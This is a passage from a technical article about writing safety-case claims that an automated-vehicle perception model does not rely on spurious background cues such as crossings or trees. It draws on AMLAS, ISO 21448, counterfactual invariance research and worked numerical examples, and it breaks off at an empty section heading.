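# Arguing in a safety case that a perception model does not rely on spurious cues

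## What is a perception safety case, and what is a spurious cue?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and defence equipment, and developers of automated vehicles now write them too. The vehicle's perception model, a trained model that turns sensor data into detected objects, fits this practice badly. A typical example is a camera-based object detector, which takes an image and returns a box and a label such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign" for each object it finds.

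Engineers can check conventional software against a written specification, but nobody has a usable specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Developers instead train the model on many labelled images, which strengthens whatever features help to predict the labels. These features include legs and heads, but also a zebra crossing if most of the pedestrians in the images happen to be standing on one. A model that relies on the crossing can pass its tests and still miss a person who crosses the road somewhere else, so the safety case has to address that possibility.

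### How a safety case sets out its argument

Safety engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standardised graphical notation that Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how the claim breaks down into smaller claims, and a justification gives the reason for choosing that strategy. Context fixes the scope within which the claim holds, an assumption states what the argument takes for granted, and a solution is the evidence at the bottom. An invented and much shortened case for a pedestrian detector might read:

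- Goal: the detector finds pedestrians in the vehicle's path early enough for the vehicle to stop.
- Context: city streets with a 50 km/h limit, by day, in dry weather or light rain.
- Strategy: argue separately over missed, false and misplaced detections (justification: the hazard analysis found no other detector error that leads to a collision).
- Assumption: the camera delivers clean frames at its rated speed.
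- Solution: a test report showing recall above 97% on verification data.

Recall is the share of the objects present that the model detects. Verification data are data kept from the developers and used to check whether the finished model meets its safety requirements.

The weak step in this example is the one from the test report, on the last line, to the goal, on the first. The report is about a collection of images and the goal is about streets, so the reader has to accept that what held in the images will hold in the streets. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Dependence on the crossing would be a defeater for this step, even though the test report would still be accurate.

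### From a hazard on the road to a requirement on the model

A figure such as 97% should be derived from an analysis of what can go wrong with the vehicle. Paterson and colleagues work through one such derivation to illustrate AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York first issued as guidance in 2021. AMLAS has six stages that run alongside development: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It includes a GSN argument pattern for each stage.

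Their hazard is a vehicle that misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. The analysts first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then consider how many signs the vehicle will meet, how many camera frames it will capture of each, and how far from a sign it must start braking. From this they derive the safety requirement that the detector must correctly detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections to under 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

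These still have to become something a developer can measure on a model. In the example, this is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a single score that combines recall, precision (the share of detections that are right) and the placement of the boxes. The model must maintain that score across the variations listed in a table, which are rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. The table is only illustrative, but none of its rows concern what stands behind or beside the sign, so a model that recognised stop signs partly by the junction around them could satisfy every row.

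*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) quotes a similar refinement for pedestrians from earlier work. The vehicle must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, so the detector must place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position. Because the requirement mentions the crossing, a team that collects data to match it will mostly film people at crossings.

Salay and colleagues are concerned that many safety cases never connect a detector's performance to the vehicle's crash rate. They cite a template that sets a limit on crashes per million miles and claims that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but doesn't argue how the second figure affects the first. To make the connection, they define a hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a vehicle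 waiting to turn left could crash if it fails to detect an oncoming car for several frames in a row. The same errors might be harmless if the oncoming car were far away.

Two standards documents supply the rest of the vocabulary. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers what the industry calls the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning harm that arises although no component has failed. Three of its terms matter in what follows:

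- The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, traffic and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to operate.
- A functional insufficiency is a limitation of specification or performance that can cause unsafe behaviour although nothing has broken.
- A triggering condition is a circumstance in the world that turns a functional insufficiency into unsafe behaviour.

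The ISO subcommittee responsible for vehicle electronics issued the newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO uses for material short of a full standard, and ISO's catalogue already lists it for revision. It applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build a safety argument. A month earlier, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) judged in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that automotive AI safety standards reflected less awareness than general AI standards of how far a system's behaviour depends on data.

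### What makes a cue spurious

A spurious cue is an input feature that is not part of the object and that correlates with the correct answer in the data but may not do so in operation. Researchers also use the terms "shortcut" and "context bias". One example is the crossing under a pedestrian. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* that German signs warning of wildlife mostly stand on rural roads and signs warning of children mostly in towns, so a model can partly infer the sign from nearby trees or houses. Models that plan the driving can also rely on spurious cues. According to Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) in *CADET*, planners trained to imitate human drivers can tie a decision to a roadside object or a building facade that happened to be there when the driver acted. In simulated images, the cue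 may be something no human would notice, such as an unnaturally sharp edge around every inserted figure.

Background can be a legitimate cue. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the field, finds that surroundings can make detection more accurate in difficult scenes but cause problems when an object appears outside its usual place. Whether a background cue is spurious therefore depends largely on the ODD. On a fenced shuttle route where people can cross only at marked points, pedestrians may never be in the road away from a crossing, but on an ordinary city street they often are. Sielemann and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether a given correlation is spurious or legitimate. A safety case has to settle that question for its own ODD before it can claim anything about cues.

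A model relies on a cue if its output changes, or its performance drops, when the cue changes and the object does not. The presence of a cue in the data does not prove that a model uses it. Son, Almutairi and Kusari documented such reliance in driving detectors in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). They trained several detectors on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, and measured mean average precision on the 500 held-out validation images, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one sufficiently. They then cut out the road users, pasted them onto random pictures without prominent objects, and tested the detectors again. On average over six such tests, the score of a detector built on the ResNet-50 network fell from 67.6 to 44.5 points, and that of YOLOv11, a more recent version of a widely used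 detector family, fell from 59.6 to 32.8.

Some of that loss may come from the pasting, which leaves hard edges and mismatched light. Son and colleagues therefore also ran a test that left the images unaltered. They set the model's early internal activations to zero wherever the image showed one kind of background, such as road, and counted the objects that the model no longer found. With the ResNet-50 detector on the same validation images, 7 of 88 pairings of object and background showed a significant loss of at least 8%, which suggests that the dependence is concentrated in particular pairings. In a single simulated scene, masking the road reduced the number of vehicles that another detector found from three out of four to one. The experiments show that the detectors rely on surroundings, but they provide much less evidence about how often this would matter in traffic, where pedestrians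 do not appear against unrelated photographs.

In a safety case, the kind of error matters as much as its size. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five general-purpose detectors on everyday photographs with replaced backgrounds. Missed objects per image rose by 90% to 227%, while false detections fell. Faster R-CNN, which had the largest rise in misses, still kept 0.89 of its original average precision across the range of backgrounds. A team that tracked only average precision, the usual summary score, would have seen a modest decline while the detector missed more than three times as many objects. Because edited images can mislead, Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted objects in unedited photographs by how well they matched their scene, and report the same dependence on context.

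### Why a held-out test does not reveal reliance

Developers normally test a model on images held out from training. This catches a model that has memorised its training images, but not one that uses a spurious cue, because the held-out images usually come from the same source as the training images, and the cue predicts the answer just as well in them.

The arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the share of pedestrians in the test data who appear with the cue. Then

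recall = *p* × (recall with the cue) + (1 − *p*) × (recall without the cue).

Suppose that 980 of 1,000 pedestrians in the verification data stand at a crossing, and that the model detects 99% of those but only 40% of the other 20. Its overall recall is 97.8%, which meets the 97% requirement in the invented safety case above. If the vehicle then drives where one pedestrian in five crosses elsewhere, recall drops to 87.2%, and the share of pedestrians missed is nearly six times that in the verification data. Collecting ten times as many images from the same source would only make the 97.8% estimate more precise. If every pedestrian in the data stood at a crossing, a model that relied on the crossing's stripes could score the same as one that relied on pedestrians' legs.

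Researchers who study spurious cues therefore judge a model by its worst group, the one in which cue and label disagree (*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, 2026). This helps, but someone must first suspect that the crossing is a cue and label it in the data. The group may also be too small to give a precise estimate. If a model finds 8 of the 20 pedestrians in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 19% to 64%.

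Sielemann and colleagues measured the effect under unusually controlled conditions. They rendered synthetic images of 82 classes of traffic sign, once with each sign in its most probable surroundings and once with the surroundings shuffled, and trained the same networks on each version. On test images with the probable surroundings, the networks trained on such images consistently scored higher than those trained on shuffled ones. The advantage never reached a tenth of a percentage point, since all the networks scored above 99%, so this is not evidence of danger on the road. It does establish the direction of the error in a same-source test, because the networks whose training had encouraged them to use the background scored higher.

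Detectors for roadside cameras had shown the same weakness on a larger scale. A roadside camera never moves, so all its images have the same background, and *SGV3D* (2024) attributes detectors' poor performance at new sites to overfitting on those backgrounds and camera positions. *MOSE* (2024) divided a roadside dataset by site, with 16 scenes for training and 5 unseen ones for validation. Both detectors it compared did markedly worse on the unseen scenes than on familiar ones. New sites change the camera angle as well as the background, so the drop can't be attributed to background alone, but testing only on familiar scenes would not have revealed it.

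### How reliance becomes a hazard

Suppose a vehicle's detector relies on crossings to detect pedestrians, and a person steps out in front of the vehicle between parked cars, halfway along a block. The camera works, the software runs as built, and the person is in plain view, but the detector returns nothing and the vehicle keeps its speed. In ISO 21448 terms, the reliance on crossings is the functional insufficiency, and the pedestrian away from the crossing is the triggering condition. Both are well within the ODD of a city vehicle.

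Reliance on a spurious cue also undermines the reason for tolerating some errors in a safety requirement. The stop-sign requirement allows a miss in 5% of frames because the vehicle captures many frames of each sign, so a later frame can make up for an earlier miss. If misses were independent, the chance of missing ten frames in a row would be about one in ten trillion. But the surroundings of a sign or a pedestrian hardly change from one frame to the next, so a detector that fails because its cue is absent will probably keep failing throughout the approach. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 metres every second. In the worst case, a 5% miss rate means that the vehicle detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and misses the other sign in all of them.

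Radar, lidar or a second camera model may still detect what the first model missed, and the safety case can take credit for them if it shows that they do not fail in the same places as the first model. Per-frame recall cannot settle this. The error sequences in Salay and colleagues' misperception patterns are closer to what the vehicle encounters, provided that the test drives include people crossing the road away from a crossing.

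## What exactly would the claim of no reliance on spurious cues say?

A team that suspects its detector of relying on crossings might add this goal to the safety case: "The detector does not rely on crossings to find pedestrians." An assessor could not check that claim because "rely" has several senses. It can refer to a change in the detector's output, a drop in its performance, or the computation inside the model. The same detector can rely on crossings in one of the first two senses but not the other. Each sense requires different evidence, so the team has to choose one before testing.

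### Three versions of the claim

For one pedestrian in one camera frame, the cue *Z* is 1 if the pedestrian is on a crossing and 0 if not. *X*(1) and *X*(0) are the frames the camera would record in the two cases if nothing else in the scene differed, and together they form a counterfactual pair. The result *D* is 1 if the detector returns a correctly labelled box that sufficiently overlaps the pedestrian, and 0 otherwise.

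- Version A (behavioural invariance): over the pedestrians in the ODD, the probability that *D*(*X*(1)) differs from *D*(*X*(0)) is at most a stated ε, such as 1%.
- Version B (subdomain performance): recall meets its threshold among pedestrians on crossings and, counted separately, among pedestrians away from them.
- Version C (mechanism): no internal activation that carries information about the crossing affects *D*.

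Some cues can also point to the wrong answer, and version B must then cover the reversed case. If a model partly infers a wildlife warning from nearby trees, the team must check its recall on wildlife signs among houses. For a crossing, the reversed case is an empty crossing. The likely error there is a false detection, so version B also needs a limit on false detections. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, sorts data the same way, with one group per combination of label and cue.

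### Where the versions disagree

Suppose a team could photograph every pedestrian twice, once on a crossing and once on plain road. If the detector misses a share *m*₁ of the people with the crossing, a share *m*₀ without it, and a share *b* both times, then its result changes for

*m*₁ + *m*₀ − 2*b*

of them. The two recall figures fix *m*₁ and *m*₀ but not *b*, so they only confine the answer to a range. The table uses an ε of 1% and a recall requirement of 95%.

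| Recall with crossing | Recall without | Results that change | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 2% to 4% | fails | meets |
| 96% | 96% | 0% to 8% | depends on *b* | meets |
| 80% | 80% | 0% to 40% | depends on *b* | fails |
| 99% | 40% | 59% to 61% | fails | fails |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | meets | fails |

The detector in the first row is good enough in both places, although the crossing influences it. The detector at 80% meets version A if it misses the same people both times, even though it overlooks one pedestrian in five in both places. A detector that never reports anything would also be perfectly invariant, because its output never changes.

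*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) formalised a similar pair of requirements for changes such as frost, blur and brightness. "Correctness-preservation" means that accuracy on the altered images is no lower than on the originals, and "prediction-preservation" means that the model gives the same answers as before. The paper illustrates the difference with three photographs and six copies at altered brightness. The classifier was right on a third of each set, so it preserved correctness, but it changed its answer on one of the six copies, so it did not preserve predictions. A model can therefore pass the first test while being wrong two times out of three, so version B has to state an absolute threshold as well as compare the two groups. Prediction-preservation has the practical advantage that nobody has to label the altered images. Version A shares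 this advantage when the edit leaves the object alone.

Version C is the strictest of the three. If nothing that carries information about the crossing affects the result, the result can't change with the crossing, so C implies A with ε = 0. The reverse does not hold. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an example in which a cue adds 2 to an intermediate number, but the output depends only on whether that number is odd or even, so the cue never changes the output. Similarly, a detector could carry information about crossings in activations that it uses for other purposes, and still detect the same people with and without a crossing.

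### Which version a safety requirement needs

The requirement should be version B, because a missed pedestrian is in the same danger whatever caused the miss. B also makes the safety case less dependent on knowing how often each kind of input occurs in the ODD. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) defines the acceptance criterion as a minimum probability that the system meets its guarantees, given that an input satisfies the stated assumptions. That probability depends on the input frequencies, which Burton notes engineers can never characterise perfectly for automated driving. If recall is at least 95% both on and off crossings, overall recall is at least 95% for any mixture of the two, so the team doesn't need to know how many people cross mid-block.

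Burton also says a requirement might guarantee that errors are distributed equally across classes of input. On its own, that guarantee would allow the detector at 80% in both places.

Some requirements work already has the form of version B. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the requirement that a lane-centring system leave its safe area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, and derives limits including a recall above 0.910 for lane markings. It then treats robustness as meeting the same performance requirements in each of a set of partial operational domains that together cover the ODD. Salay and colleagues likewise split the permitted rate of misperceptions by condition, with one bound on how often the condition occurs and another on how often the detector errs in it. "No crossing near the pedestrian"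 could be one such domain or condition, but somebody has to propose it. Shahbeigi and colleagues advise leaving out attributes that are irrelevant to the model, such as air temperature, to limit the number of combinations. A team that had never suspected that the model relied on crossings would leave them out as irrelevant too.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, does not include such a condition. It requires the learned component to recognise pedestrians satisfactorily in normal operation and to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data, so that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily. Neither part of this requirement mentions cues. If the training data showed people only at crossings, the second part could even increase the danger, because the component might reject a person elsewhere as unfamiliar.

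Version A is useful as supporting evidence because B does not show why recall is low. People who cross mid-block often step out from between parked cars, so a detector that does not rely on crossings may still miss more of them. A counterfactual pair keeps the person, the distance and the parked cars the same, so it separates reliance on the crossing from the effect of the parked cars. But A cannot replace B. A detector could give the same result for every pedestrian after someone edited the crossing out of the image, and still miss mid-block pedestrians on the road because parked cars partly hide them.

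Version C is useful when the safety case has to cover conditions that were not tested. A pass on A or B covers only the crossings, weather and people in the sample. Good evidence that the detector computes its detections from legs, heads and outlines would give a reason to expect similar results with a new style of crossing. It would also help a team repair a detector that had failed B. It is unclear whether anyone can produce such evidence for a modern detector. Requiring C would also rule out safe detectors, including any that encode the crossing harmlessly, and would not guarantee that a detector that met it finds enough people.

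### When context is legitimate evidence

One could reasonably object that a good detector should use the crossing as a cue. A half-hidden shape is more likely to be a person beside a crossing than beside a hedge, and a driver who ignored this would be a worse driver. *The Clever Hans Mirage* defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, so by that definition a crossing is not spurious.

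Theory partly supports the objection. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study prediction when some causes of the outcome are unobserved. In their running example, the outcome is *C*₁ + *C*₂ plus noise. The available inputs are *C*₂ and a proxy, *C*₁ − *C*₂ plus noise, which has no effect on the outcome but carries information about the missing cause, *C*₁. Every term has a variance of 1. The mean squared error works out at 2 for a predictor fitted without the proxy and 1.5 for one fitted with it. If extra noise of variance *v* is added to the proxy after fitting, the second figure rises to 1.5 + *v*/4, so using the proxy makes predictions worse once *v* exceeds 2. Similarly, a crossing provides information about the hidden half of a pedestrian, and it helps as long as people keep to crossings.

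Zuo and Wang propose deciding for each environment whether to use the proxy, based on statistics of the unlabelled inputs. That suits a hospital whose measurements have all shifted together. But a car can meet one person on a crossing and another between parked cars in the same minute, so a single choice for the whole environment would not protect the second person.

The reply to the objection depends on which errors the context causes. Suppose the visible part of a half-hidden shape is four times as likely to come from a person as from something else, and the odds of a person before looking at the shape are 1 to 1 at a crossing and 1 to 9 elsewhere. The probability of a person is then 80% at the crossing and 31% elsewhere. A detector that reports anything above 50% will find the first person and miss the second. Both results follow correctly from the probabilities, and this threshold minimises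 the total number of errors if misses and false detections count the same. The miss also comes with the benefit of using context, because a crossing can only make a person more probable if its absence makes a person less probable.

But a miss and a false detection are not equally serious. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) treats reducing misses as the primary safety objective in training a pedestrian detector. If a team judges a miss to be nine times as bad as a false detection, the threshold that minimises expected harm falls from 50% to 10%, and the detector reports both shapes. The context still affects the probability, but the second person is now detected. The lower threshold also produces more false detections, since 69% of such shapes away from crossings are not people, and a car that keeps braking for bins endangers the traffic behind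 it.

Even at 10%, context will determine whether the detector reports some fainter shapes. The requirement therefore has to state how much of a person must be visible, at what distance and in what light, before a miss counts against the detector. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* offers a starting point, because it sorts missed pedestrians by whether other people or objects in the street hide them. For people who meet the stated visibility, recall must reach its threshold even without a crossing. The crossing may help the detector find less visible people it would otherwise have missed, provided that false detections stay within their own limit.

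Engineers can justify that rule without a full definition of a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes partial specifications built from necessary and sufficient conditions. A system can rule out an object that fails a necessary condition, such as being less than eight feet tall. Standing near a crossing is not a necessary condition for being a pedestrian, so a detector should not rule out a clearly visible person because there is no crossing nearby.

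### Counterfactual invariance

Version A has a close relative in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor *f* counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for all values *z* and *z*′, with exceptions of probability zero at most. This is version A with ε = 0, applied to the whole output of the model.

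Ordinary data contain only one member of each pair, since a camera records a person either on the crossing or off it. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for consequences of invariance that show up in ordinary data. They divide the input into a part that *Z* does not influence, a part that does not influence the label *Y* (or that *Y* does not influence, if the label comes first), and a part connected to both. An invariant predictor can use only the first part. Depending on how the data arose, it must then satisfy one of these conditions:

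- If the label causes the input, *f*(*X*) is independent of *Z* among cases with the same label.
- If the input causes the label, and *Z* and *Y* are associated through a common cause but not through the selection of the data, *f*(*X*) is independent of *Z* overall.
- If the input causes the label, the association comes from selection and not from a common cause, and the association is purely spurious, *f*(*X*) is again independent of *Z* among cases with the same label. "Purely spurious" means that the part of the input untouched by *Z* would be enough to predict the label once *Z* is known.

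Pedestrian detection resembles the first case because a person's presence causes the pixels. Recall and the rate of false detections should therefore each be the same on and off crossings. The second condition would be wrong here because it would require the detector to report people equally often at crossings and elsewhere, although there are more people at crossings. The detector could meet that condition only by missing people at crossings or reporting people who aren't there elsewhere. Veitch and colleagues trained language models on product reviews and found that a penalty matching the causal structure made the models less sensitive to swapped words, while a mismatched penalty made them more sensitive on one dataset.

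Invariance helps in new places under certain conditions. Suppose the association between crossings and pedestrians changes from one city to the next, while the causal relationships and the overall frequency of pedestrians stay the same. Then, in the first case above, the invariant predictor that performs best in the old city is also the best invariant predictor in the new one. It may still fall short of 95% recall. A detector that isn't invariant may do better, because an invariant detector must ignore anything that the person and the crossing shape together, such as the way legs interrupt the white stripes, even if that is informative in every city.

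Veitch and colleagues give two reasons why a detector can pass the independence test without being invariant. First, the test compares groups, whereas invariance concerns each individual case. Second, the data may lack some values of *Z*, or the causal graph may omit a common cause. The 80% detector in the table illustrates the first reason. Its recall is the same in both groups, but its result could change for up to 40% of pedestrians if *Z* changed. Fawkes and Evans later proved more generally that, for a yes-or-no output, no set of independence conditions limits how often the output changes.

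Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, reach a more hopeful result. They show that invariance and the appropriate group test are equivalent if the association is purely spurious and the causal graph is "faithful", meaning that no effects cancel exactly. The disagreement is about the faithfulness assumption. Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident, but a developer could produce it by adjusting the training until two recall figures match. The figures can match because the model detects some pedestrians at crossings that it would otherwise miss, and misses as many others that it would otherwise detect. A safety case that cites equal recall as proof of invariance would have to rule this out, and the direct way is to test pairs.

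An invariant detector can also fail the test on real streets. Veitch and colleagues say their main limitation is the assumption that the part of the input *Z* does not affect is also statistically independent of *Z*. Parked cars break that assumption because they hide more people mid-block than at crossings, where parking is usually forbidden. Fawkes and Evans give a more general condition, that an invariant predictor's output is independent of the cue once a suitable set of other variables is held fixed. For a detector, that means comparing people at the same distance, in the same light and with the same share of the body visible.

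Fawkes and Evans also give a reason never to set ε = 0 in a requirement. In almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only inputs that the cue does not affect, so it must be constant if the cue affects every input. White stripes reflect light and can change a camera's exposure across the whole frame, so a perfectly invariant detector might have to give the same answer for every image.

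These difficulties apply to version A. Version B is about groups, so a team can estimate it from ordinary labelled images without a causal graph.

### One named cue or every cue

All three versions so far refer to a single cue. A safety case will usually have a cue list, a written list of the suspected spurious cues that its data checks and tests address, and a requirement can refer to each entry. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest a fixed order of parts for such requirements, including the context, the metric, the threshold and the confidence. With invented figures, version B for crossings could read:

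"On city streets in daylight, for pedestrians on the vehicle's planned path who are within 40 metres and at least half visible, recall per frame SHALL be at least 95%, with 95% confidence, separately for those within 10 metres of a crossing and for those who are not."

A supporting requirement in the form of version A would count only the changes that endanger someone:

"For the same pedestrians, the probability that removing the crossing turns a detection into a miss SHALL be at most 1%, with 95% confidence."

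The claim that many readers will take from "no reliance on spurious cues" is much larger:

"For the same pedestrians, no feature outside the pedestrian's outline SHALL reduce recall below 95%."

No finite series of tests could establish that a model relies on no spurious cues, because nobody can list every feature of a street, though a single counterexample would refute the claim. There is also no natural boundary between spurious features and others. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers and found that only 12 defined spuriousness in causal terms. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was whether a correlation generalises to new data, but researchers rarely specified which data. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to hold in every possible distribution, all correlations would be spurious. Even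 legs would count as a spurious cue for pedestrians, because on a street of shop windows many legs belong to mannequins.

Limiting the claim to the ODD does not fully solve the problem. If a detector has 97% recall, the 3% of pedestrians it misses are themselves a subdomain with zero recall. Version B would therefore require a perfect detector if it meant "at least 95% in every subdomain, however drawn". The claim makes sense only for subdomains that someone can describe in advance, for example by a crossing, a shadow or a type of road surface, so it again depends on a list.

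What a team can reasonably claim about every cue is partly a claim about how it searched:

"Recall SHALL meet its threshold with and without each cue on the cue list. The team SHALL search for further cues by the stated methods and SHALL add to the list any feature whose removal lowers recall by more than two percentage points."

An assessor can check both sentences. The cue list then belongs in the context of the safety case's goal, so that a reader can see which cues the claim covers. The possibility that the search missed a cue remains in the safety case as a defeater.

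## What does AMLAS require of data, and would it expose a spurious cue?

AMLAS covers data in the third of its six stages, after the team has written safety requirements for the model. In this stage, the team works out what the data must be like for a model to meet those requirements. This is a natural point to notice that nearly every pedestrian in the images stands on a crossing, but whether the team notices depends largely on what it put in the safety requirements.

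### The data stage, step by step

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the stage into four activities. The team first derives data requirements from the safety requirements. It also writes a justification report, usually based on expert review and statistical analysis, explaining why data that meets the data requirements would be good enough.

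The team then generates three separate data sets. The developers build models with the development data, compare them on the internal test data, and never see the verification data. A data generation log records the decisions made while collecting, labelling and augmenting the images.

In the third activity, the team checks the data against the requirements. If the data fall short, AMLAS requires a recorded justification, but not necessarily more data. The guidance gives the example of JAAD, an open dataset that a team might use to develop a pedestrian detector. Its labels and range of poses are good, but it shows few types of crossing, so the team may have to justify using it. This example is related to the crossing cue, but it concerns the variety of crossings, not the shortage of people away from crossings.

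Finally, the team fills in an argument pattern for the safety case. In outline it reads:

- Claim: the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
  - Subclaim: the data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the safety requirements. The evidence is the justification report.
  - Subclaim: the data meet the data requirements. The evidence is the validation results, set out separately for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

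The first subclaim requires only that the data make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues concede that data alone cannot guarantee that the model will satisfy them. Even if 98% of the pedestrians in the data stand on crossings, a team could defend the subclaim, because it is possible to develop a model that relies on legs and heads. If the developers ended up with a model that relies on the crossings, the data argument would still contain no false claims, and only the later verification stage could reveal the problem. The 2025 journal version of AMLAS, by Paterson and colleagues, lists how to justify the data criteria from a safety perspective among its open questions.

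### The four criteria

In AMLAS, "shall" marks a requirement, while notes and examples only clarify. The table lists what the data requirements must specify under each criterion, with an example from the guidance.

| Criterion | What the team must specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the intended operating domain | Images taken from a sensor position like the one on the vehicle, which rules out aerial views |
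| Completeness | How far the data must cover a set of measurable dimensions of the operating domain | Images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and under street lighting in towns |
| Accuracy | How accurate the data must be, including the labels | Labels that record each pedestrian's position at the point nearest the roadway |
| Balance | How the samples must be distributed | A stated share of women in data for a medical model, after one such model was trained on 93.6% male patients |

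Relevance requirements can exclude some cues. One example limits X-ray images to the machine types used in UK hospitals, which keeps processing artefacts from other machines out of the development data. For a pedestrian detector on European roads, AMLAS notes that the images should include the road furniture of the target countries. This brings the surroundings into the check, but only to confirm that the furniture is present. If railings appear in the images only where there are pedestrians, the data pass this check but contain a new cue. In the journal version's example, the team removes irrelevant signs from German images reused for UK roads but doesn't compare the surroundings.

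Of the AMLAS data criteria, only completeness and balance could expose a correlation between a cue and a label. Accuracy could not, because a pedestrian can be labelled correctly whatever stands next to them.

### Completeness and the stated dimensions

Hawkins and colleagues require the team to show that the data sufficiently cover all the dimensions of variation stated in the safety requirements. They illustrate this with a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes. The dimensions are seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, so the number of combinations is

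43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856.

A systematic check might find that the data contain no example of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will never have complete data. The team should identify the gaps and explain why they do not undermine the system's assurance.

Images could fill all 16,856 combinations even if every wildlife warning stood among trees, because none of the dimensions describes the background. Suppose the team adds five yes/no cues: trees behind the sign, houses behind it, a junction, a parked vehicle and a second sign on the same pole. The number of combinations is then

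16,856 × 2⁵ = 539,392.

At ten images per combination, the team would need about 5.4 million images instead of about 170,000, and a project manager could reasonably refuse to pay for the extra images.

The team doesn't need every combination to find a correlation, though. A table of the 43 sign classes against one yes/no cue has 86 cells, and five such tables have 430. If no wildlife sign has houses behind it, one of those cells will be empty. Separate tables wouldn't show a correlation that appears only in fog, but they would show the simple ones, and most projects could manage the work. However, under AMLAS the team has no reason to record the five cues unless the safety requirements or the description of the operating environment mention them.

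### The earlier York definition

The four criteria come from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey by Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson. Calinescu and Paterson later helped to write AMLAS. In the survey, completeness concerns how the samples are distributed, particularly whether "suitable distributions and combinations of features are present". For example, a set of animal pictures is not complete if background and type of animal are inappropriately correlated.

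Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson give the same definition and example in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, practical guidance they wrote for the York assurance programme. Safety engineers who followed it would therefore have treated a spurious correlation as a defect in the data.

An invented data set of 2,000 images shows how far this differs from coverage of stated dimensions:

| | Trees behind | Houses behind | Total |
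|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife warning | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Children warning | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

All four combinations are present. The two classes are the same size, and so are the two kinds of background. The data set could pass checks of coverage and balance even if the team had listed background as a dimension. But someone who saw only the background could name the sign correctly 98% of the time. Under the earlier definition, an assessor could reject the data for that reason alone.

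The assessor would first have to show that the correlation was "inappropriate", and *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* does not explain how. The survey judges completeness against the intended operational domain. Wildlife warnings on German roads stand mostly among trees, so a developer could argue that the correlation is appropriate. The subdomain version of the claim (version B above) gives a clearer test, which is whether there are enough wildlife signs among houses to train on and to measure recall. Twenty are too few, even if that proportion matches the roads.

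The survey also lists measuring completeness across the operational domain as an open challenge. AMLAS improves on earlier practice by giving an assessor something to count, but it no longer treats the correlation as a defect in itself. An engineer who noticed the trees could once have called the data incomplete immediately. Under AMLAS, the engineer must first have the background included in the safety requirements, and then ask for more than one image per combination.

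Two checks from the survey would still help. The first looks for regions of the data that contain only one class. The second treats a surprisingly strong correlation between a feature and the label as a possible sign of leakage, meaning that the training data contain information the system won't have in operation. The survey's example is a patient number that happens to reveal who has already been diagnosed. A developer can delete a column of patient numbers but can't delete the trees the same way, because they are part of the photograph. Either check can find the trees only after someone has recorded which images contain them.

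### Where a claim about cues could attach

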